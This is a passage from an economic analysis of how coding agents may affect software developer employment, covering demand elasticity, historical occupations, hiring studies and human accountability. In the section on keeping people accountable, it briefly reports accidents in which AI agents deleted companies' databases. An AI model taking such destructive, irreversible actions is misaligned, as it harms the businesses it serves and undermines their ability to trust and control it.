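| Factory weavers (rose, then fell) | Strong, later weak | Partial | Easy | Nobody | Over a century | Slow |
| Accountants (rose) | Strong | Partial | Easy | Managers, in part | Yes | Slow |
| Bookkeeping clerks (fell) | Weak | Partial | Easy | Payroll services, in part | Little to begin with | Slow |
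| Inventory clerks (rose) | Strong | Partial | Hard | Less skilled workers | Yes | Slow |
| Typesetters (fell) | Moderate | Nearly complete | Hard | Designers | Yes, for designers | Fast |
| Drafters (fell) | Weak | Partial | Easy, then harder | Engineers, architects | About a decade | Slow |
| Typists (fell) | Moderate | Nearly complete | Easy | Managers | Until the 1980s | Slow |
| Bank tellers (steady, then fell) | Moderate | Partial | Easy | Customers | About 30 years | Slow, then faster |
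| Telephone operators (fell) | Weak | Partial | Easy | Callers | Until about 1930 | Overnight in each city |
| Programmers and developers (rose) | Strong | Partial | Easy | Spreadsheet users, in part | Over 50 years | Slow |

In these cases, the best guide to whether an occupation lost jobs is whether people outside it could take over the work. Typesetters, drafters, typists, tellers and operators all lost jobs once designers, engineers, managers or customers could do the work themselves. Bookkeeping clerks are the main exception, because their jobs went mostly to software and cheaper bookkeeping created little extra work. Accountants and programmers also lost work to other people, but demand for their work grew faster than they lost it. Partial automation is a less reliable guide to job losses than it seems, since several occupations shrank even though people kept some of the work. These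 are ten well-known cases rather than a random sample, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Other lists of conditions overlap with this one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use three: how demand responds, how much is automated, and whether new tasks appear. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans also asks whether people do their remaining tasks better once they have more time for them, and whether firms redesign the job. Both questions are hard to answer from job counts.

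### Thirty per cent of the labour, or ninety

Suppose that agents remove 30 per cent of the labour in each piece of delivered software, that labour is its whole cost, and that competition passes the saving on to customers. The price falls to 70 per cent of its old level. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 1.71 times as much software, each unit needs 0.7 times as much labour, and the number of developer jobs rises by 20 per cent. In general, if agents remove a share *a* of the labour, they multiply the number of jobs by

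$$(1-a)^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the demand elasticity.

| Labour removed | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −16% | 0 | +20% | +43% |
| 50% | −29% | 0 | +41% | +100% |
| 90% | −68% | 0 | +216% | +900% |

These changes are relative to what would have happened without agents. Demand for software was growing anyway, so the number of developers could keep rising even where the table shows a loss.

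The top row is closest to current evidence. Demirer and colleagues measured a 30 per cent rise in releases, which means about 23 per cent less labour per release. Lines of code rose far more, but that is irrelevant here because customers pay for working software.

The 20 per cent gain also depends heavily on assumptions about costs. If developers account for only half the cost of software, and sales, support and hosting account for the rest, the price falls by 15 per cent and the same 30 per cent saving in labour cuts developer jobs by 11 per cent. If labour is the whole cost but the agents cost a tenth of the old price, developer jobs fall by 2 per cent.

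The bottom row should not be taken literally, because jobs would triple at an elasticity of 1.5 only if customers bought 32 times as much software as before. The formula assumes that customers respond as readily to the last price cut as to the first, but they presumably order the most valuable software first.

Suppose instead that the value of further uses falls evenly, as in the earlier example of cloth, and that the elasticity is still 1.5 at today's price. Customers would then want only two and a half times as much software even if it were free. Removing 30 per cent of the labour would raise jobs by between 1 and 2 per cent, and removing 90 per cent would cut them by 76 per cent. Small price changes today would have much the same effect under both assumptions, so they would do little to show whether removing 90 per cent of the labour would triple the number of jobs or eliminate three quarters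 of them.

Real demand probably lies somewhere between the two, and past experience helps little in estimating where. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, calculates that output per developer rose 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025, which means each unit of output needed 60 per cent less labour. That took 22 years, during which smartphones and cloud computing created many new uses for software. Nobody has seen how customers respond when the price of software falls to a tenth within a few years.

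### Estimates of the elasticity of software demand

The few estimates of the price elasticity of demand for software are mostly above one. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* reported early in 2026 that, in official data on American business investment, a 10 per cent fall in software prices is associated with a 20 per cent rise in spending. If that means spending in dollars, the quantity bought rises by a third and the elasticity is about 2.7. If the figures are already adjusted for prices, it is about 1.7. The link may not be causal, because firms may have wanted more software for other reasons in the years when its price fell fastest.

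The elasticity has probably not been constant. Cette and Lopez's *ICT demand behaviour* covers information and communication technology as a whole in 11 countries from 1981 to 2005. In each country the price elasticity fell from about 2 at the start of the 1980s to about 1 in the mid-2000s. These figures include hardware, so they apply only loosely to software, but they are the best available reason not to project an old elasticity forward. American software employment still grew quickly after the mid-2000s. If the elasticity was close to 1 by then, that growth came mainly from new uses and rising incomes.

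*Is Software Eating the World?* (Aum and Shin) gives a third estimate, based on Korean firms. It puts the elasticity of substitution between software and labour at 1.6, against 0.6 between equipment and labour. Software is a small part of most firms' costs, so the law of factor demand implies that their demand for it also has an elasticity of roughly 1.6. But in this account much of the extra demand comes from firms using software in place of other employees, so growth in software jobs would come partly at the expense of jobs elsewhere.

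Bessen's growth figures allow a cruder calculation. He estimates that American software output grows by about 9.3 per cent a year. If lower prices caused all of that growth, and prices fell as fast as output per developer rose, the elasticity of demand would be just over 2. If demand would have grown by 3 per cent a year at constant prices, the elasticity would be about 1.4. Fleming (2024) estimates that official data understate the fall in software prices by 4.4 percentage points. If the error were that large each year, output and productivity would both have grown faster than Bessen calculates, and the first elasticity would drop to about 1.6.

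Bessen concludes that demand is elastic enough for AI to keep adding developer jobs. He notes that the number of American software developers had risen by more than 400,000 since the release of ChatGPT, to a record 2.5 million in February 2026. But Crane and Soto's broader group of coders grew by only 1 per cent a year. That group includes programmers, a shrinking occupation, so some of the increase Bessen cites may come from programmers being retitled as developers. His own figures also show that output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year before 2022 and 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Unless total output speeds up to match, growth in the number of developers falls from about 5 per cent a year to about 3 per cent.

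*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* estimates that the short-run elasticity of demand for the AI models that coding agents run on is just above one, and finds limited scope for a Jevons effect. The long-run elasticity could be higher because customers need time to find new uses.

These estimates run from about 1 to 2.7. If developers account for the whole cost of software, cutting the labour needed for a given amount of software by 30 per cent would leave the number of developer jobs unchanged at the bottom of that range and raise it by 83 per cent at the top. If developers account for half the cost, the change in jobs would range from a loss of 18 per cent to a gain of 9 per cent. Demand for software is therefore probably more elastic than demand for bookkeeping or drawings was, but that does not guarantee more jobs.

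### Deciding, building and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known recent case that people will keep a large part of the work. They divide software development into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, connecting it to other systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. Agents reduce the work of writing code. The other two layers depend on a deep understanding of the business and the existing code, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep doing them however capable AI becomes.

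A 2019 paper found that earlier studies put the share of developers' time spent on coding at 9 to 61 per cent. By Brooks's arithmetic, a tool that did all the coding instantly would multiply output per developer by 1.1 to 2.6. If these estimates are right, agents could remove at most 61 per cent of the labour by doing the coding, which rules out the 90 per cent row in the table above.

Records of how developers use agents also support them. In logs that open-source developers volunteered, only 44 per cent of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved work. Changes that nobody had properly reviewed introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes that people wrote alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these figures may not represent the profession, because the developers chose to take part.

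But agents have probably already moved beyond the middle layer, since Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that interactive agents also do some of the later work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports a benchmark that gives models up to five hours to build a web application from a short specification. Nine recent models passed between 86 and 92 per cent of the functional tests on average. A model working from a short specification has to make many design decisions. However, the benchmark leaves out security, upkeep and links to a customer's other systems, and somebody else wrote the specification.

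Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the deciding left to people does not shrink as AI takes over decisions. Once every company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions about more complicated software. This is a plausible reason for human judgement to stay valuable, but it doesn't explain how many people companies would need to exercise it.

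The software entrepreneur Jim Rutt, in *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, expects more developer jobs on balance, but he doubts that the harder work will stay out of AI's reach permanently. AI that handles routine code today may handle system design later, and requirements after that. He thinks people will still be needed for some time to settle disputes, such as when the sales department and the compliance team want different things and the budget can't fully cover either. If AI can eventually turn an idea into a working system, he expects the job to become something closer to product management.

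For now, coding agents automate only part of programming work. The next condition concerns which part they automate, and the best evidence comes from hiring. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub. Large firms usually approve new software when an existing contract comes up for review, and GitHub had set those review dates before it launched its Copilot assistant for businesses in January 2023. Firms with early reviews therefore adopted Copilot sooner for reasons that had little to do with their hiring plans. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

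Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of technical staff fell by 29 per cent within a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. The fall was concentrated among beginners in coding-heavy jobs, and hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent. Firms hired as many experienced engineers as before, but the new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a postgraduate degree.

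This is close to what Autor and Thompson's model predicts when a tool removes the easier tasks, and there is no sign yet of what happened to inventory clerks. But agents can do harder tasks than Copilot could from 2023 to mid-2025, so the result may not apply to them. The hiring figures also cover only individual firms. The effect on the whole economy would differ if firms using Copilot won customers from their rivals, or if rejected beginners found jobs at smaller companies.

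### Ideas, and customers who write their own software

Stephan Schmidt, who coaches heads of technology, accepts that cheaper code will lead to far more software but expects fewer developers to write it. His *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong* (2026), published two months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, responds to optimists in general. He argues that many companies lack good ideas rather than developers, that agents save labour faster than demand grows, and that restaurant owners, teachers and coaches will build what they need without hiring anybody. He describes a freelancer who runs six projects at once, and says he built his own tools, including one for newsletters, because existing products did not suit him.

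His evidence is mostly anecdotal, but some data fit his point about ideas. Many more new apps have appeared in the app stores, but total app use has not risen. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is specific to consumer software, which competes for limited attention. They think business software has more room to grow because companies still do many tasks by hand. Coder employment has indeed kept growing outside the software industry while stalling within it.

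In Rutt's example of a manufacturer with 50 employees, "lacking ideas" may mean lacking people who can turn a need into software. The firm could use a program that reads its machines' output, tracks scrap on each shift and prepares its compliance documents. It has never ordered one, partly because of the cost and partly because nobody there can specify the program, manage its introduction or repair it. Once the rest of the work gets cheaper, the firm has a reason to hire a developer, unless the agent can also supply the missing skill. Rutt calls organisations' limited capacity to absorb software the weakest link in his own argument for more jobs.

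Restaurant owners who build their own software threaten developers' jobs less than Schmidt suggests. He says these customers never had developers, so an owner who builds a booking tool doesn't directly replace one. But the owner may cancel a subscription with a vendor that employs developers. Developers also lose the work they would have gained if software had become cheaper without becoming easier to make.

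Scientists with FORTRAN and managers with spreadsheets took over a great deal of programming, but the number of programmers still grew because demand grew faster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the case when they dismiss the idea that users will take over programming. They say people hoped for this with FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and that it never happened because the barrier was judgement rather than notation.

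Malo and colleagues looked for signs that customers now build what they used to buy. They compared the price of a subscription with the full cost of a home-made tool, which includes checking it, moving the data, hosting it, maintaining it and paying for failures. Suppose a tool costs $10,000 a year to rent. Before agents, building a replacement might have cost $100,000 plus $15,000 a year in upkeep. Cheaper coding alone would not have made that worthwhile, because the upkeep exceeds the rent. If agents cut the building cost to $10,000 and the upkeep to $8,000, the firm saves $2,000 a year and recovers the building cost in five years.

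The market evidence points in both directions.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| McKinsey survey of organisations, May–June 2026 | 32% had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with agents |
| Stack Overflow survey of developers who build in-house, 2026 | 18.6% were replacing paid vendors; 77.3% were building small scripts |
| Packaged software's share of US software investment | 46.3% in 2022, 49.6% in 2025 |
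| Share that firms build for themselves | 14.0% in 2022, 13.3% in 2025 |

An organisation counts towards the 32 per cent if it has forgone a single purchase, so the loss of sales could be tiny. The investment data stop in 2025, when agents had only just spread. They also value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so if a firm's existing staff built twice as much, the data would not show the increase. The long-term trend has been away from in-house software. According to The Economist, American firms kept about 30 per cent of their software investment in-house in the mid-1990s and half that share today.

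Home-made software still has far to go, as one extreme example shows. In 12 days in the autumn of 2026, an open-source project called Craft used agents to produce early versions of 12 applications meant to replace programs such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. They contained more than 2.6 million lines of code. In its own plans, the project rated the median application 50 per cent ready for real work.

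The effect of coding agents on jobs depends on who builds the software. Packaged software once let ten programmer-years of work replace a hundred, because a hundred companies shared one program. If agents remove 90 per cent of the labour and all hundred companies go back to writing their own programs, the total is again ten programmer-years. A vendor using the same agents would need only one, so a move from buying to building could help developers, provided the companies give them the work. Customers know what they want from software, just as designers knew what they wanted from a page. But many customers cannot yet judge whether a program is safe or correct, which is the main reason developers have so far kept more of the work than typesetters did.

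### When the tool can also do the new work

Spreadsheets recalculated a model in seconds, but people still had to interview clients, notice assumptions that made no sense and explain the results. Faster calculation increased demand for analysis, which only people could supply. An agent that writes a program can also test it, answer users' questions about it and draft the specification for the next one.

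The difference comes partly from how the two technologies work. Earlier software carried out instructions that a programmer had written. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) stress that AI instead infers rules from patterns in data. It can therefore take on tasks whose rules nobody could write down, which office software left to people.

A broader tool does not necessarily destroy more jobs. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 clerks who calculate and 100 advisers who interpret, one tool might double the output of the clerks alone, and another the output of both groups.

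| Demand elasticity | Total jobs if the tool speeds up calculation only | Total jobs if it speeds up both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 173 | 141 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 231 | 283 |

The broader tool lowers the price further, so it magnifies gains as well as losses. It also makes the break-even elasticity exactly 1 for everybody, compared with 2.41 for the clerks under the narrower tool. Optimists can fairly claim that when demand is elastic, a general-purpose tool's larger price cut increases the quantity demanded more.

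The example still assumes that a person does half of each task. With a narrow tool, that holds for the advisers, because the tool cannot do their work at all. As a general tool improves, it can reduce the human part of the calculation, the interpretation and any new task that cheaper reports create. Suppose a hospital orders a booking system that it could not previously afford. Somebody has to connect it to the patient records, deal with complaints and change it when the rules change. After earlier tools, people did that work. If an agent does most of it too, more software no longer brings much more employment.

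The simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* shows a mild version of this. When demand is very elastic, firms expand, but AI workers fill more of the new jobs, so people keep their existing jobs without getting all of the new ones. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives the condition that technology must not replace people easily, which is harder to meet when the tool can learn the remaining tasks.

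The share of a job left to people matters even if it never reaches zero. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everybody will do the other 10 per cent. Gans replies that the same automation could leave less work and fewer people doing it. He and Avi Goldfarb describe one way Amodei could be right. If the quality of a service depends on its weakest part, people who stop doing routine work can put more attention into the parts that matter, and better quality attracts customers just as a lower price does. Developers who spend the saved time on design and testing would fit this case. But Gans warns that the effect on pay becomes unpredictable once full automation is credible, because the employer then has an alternative to the worker.

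### Keeping people accountable

Narayanan and Kapoor's most important reply is that people can decide to stay in charge. Even if agents could do everything, a society could use professional norms, liability law and regulation to require a person to approve and answer for software. A software engineer would then resemble a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that supervision already takes a great deal of time. Simon Willison, a well-known developer, has said that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

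Legal requirements for human involvement are a better reason than technical limits to expect some human work to survive, because they do not disappear when a model improves. Customers may also insist on human involvement. A hospital that buys a booking system, for example, wants a company it can sue and a person it can telephone.

The crane is an awkward comparison for forecasting employment, however, because it needs an operator but does the lifting that a gang of labourers would otherwise do. Somebody has to be accountable for the software and sign for it, but that doesn't determine how many people do so. If supervising agents takes a quarter of the labour that writing the software took, customers have to buy four times as much software to keep everybody employed. If better tools then let each person supervise twice as much, customers have to buy eight times the original amount.

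Competition can also weaken the requirement. A company that reviews only one change in ten spends less on reviewers than a rival that reviews every change, so it can charge less until something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the well-known accidents, such as agents deleting companies' databases, as rare events that teach people to be careful. They also say that nobody has good data on how often companies use agents for important work without proper supervision, which they call one of the most critical gaps in the evidence. They therefore have little data to support their confidence that careless use is unusual.

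Agents are most advanced in software, where jobs have the least legal protection. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software as having very few regulatory barriers, and say that other professions are likely to have more protection. Liability matters for medical devices or payment systems, but hardly at all for the small scripts and internal tools that make up most of what in-house developers say they build. Rules could preserve many jobs building medical devices and payment systems, but customers will decide how much checking to pay for on scripts and internal tools.

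### Speed and staff turnover

In most of the older cases, the change was slow enough for employers to shrink an occupation without dismissing many people. So far this is true of software too. Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot did not increase departures, and that total technical staff did not change measurably in the first year. The 16 fewer hires a quarter amounted to less than 0.2 per cent of the average firm's workforce. Much of the wider slump in hiring was unrelated to Copilot, since the monthly hiring rate also fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent at firms that never adopted it during the study.

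Firms can make moderate staff cuts through turnover within a few years, but not extreme ones. If 12 per cent of developers leave each year and a firm replaces none of them, its developer staff shrinks by 30 per cent in less than three years, but a 90 per cent cut takes 18 years. If agents removed 90 per cent of the labour in five years and demand did not grow to match, firms would have to lay people off, even if layoffs were expensive.

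Agents' abilities have changed much faster than staff turn over. Malo and colleagues measure the length of a software task by the time a skilled person would need. They find that the length of task leading models complete with a 50 per cent success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. Adoption has been slower, but still quick compared with earlier cases such as AT&T's replacement of its manual switchboards, which took almost 60 years. By mid-2025, two and a half years after Copilot's launch, 62 per cent of the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample had bought it, and they usually gave it to most of their technical staff.

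New companies could speed up the change, because they have no existing staff to reduce. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil lists competition from businesses that start out with AI among the pessimists' reasons for expecting faster layoffs. An established software company might prefer to wait for people to leave, but it cannot wait long if a rival with a tenth of the staff takes its customers.

Slow adjustment through hiring also has a drawback that hardly appears in the older cases. Typists and drafters were leaving occupations that would permanently need fewer people. If demand for experienced developers holds up, firms that stop training beginners now will have fewer experienced people to hire later. Rutt thinks this could create a shortage even while entry-level work is disappearing. The firms Raymond and Dillon studied had already cut outside hires into experienced roles by about 13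 per cent, while filling as many of those roles from within as before.
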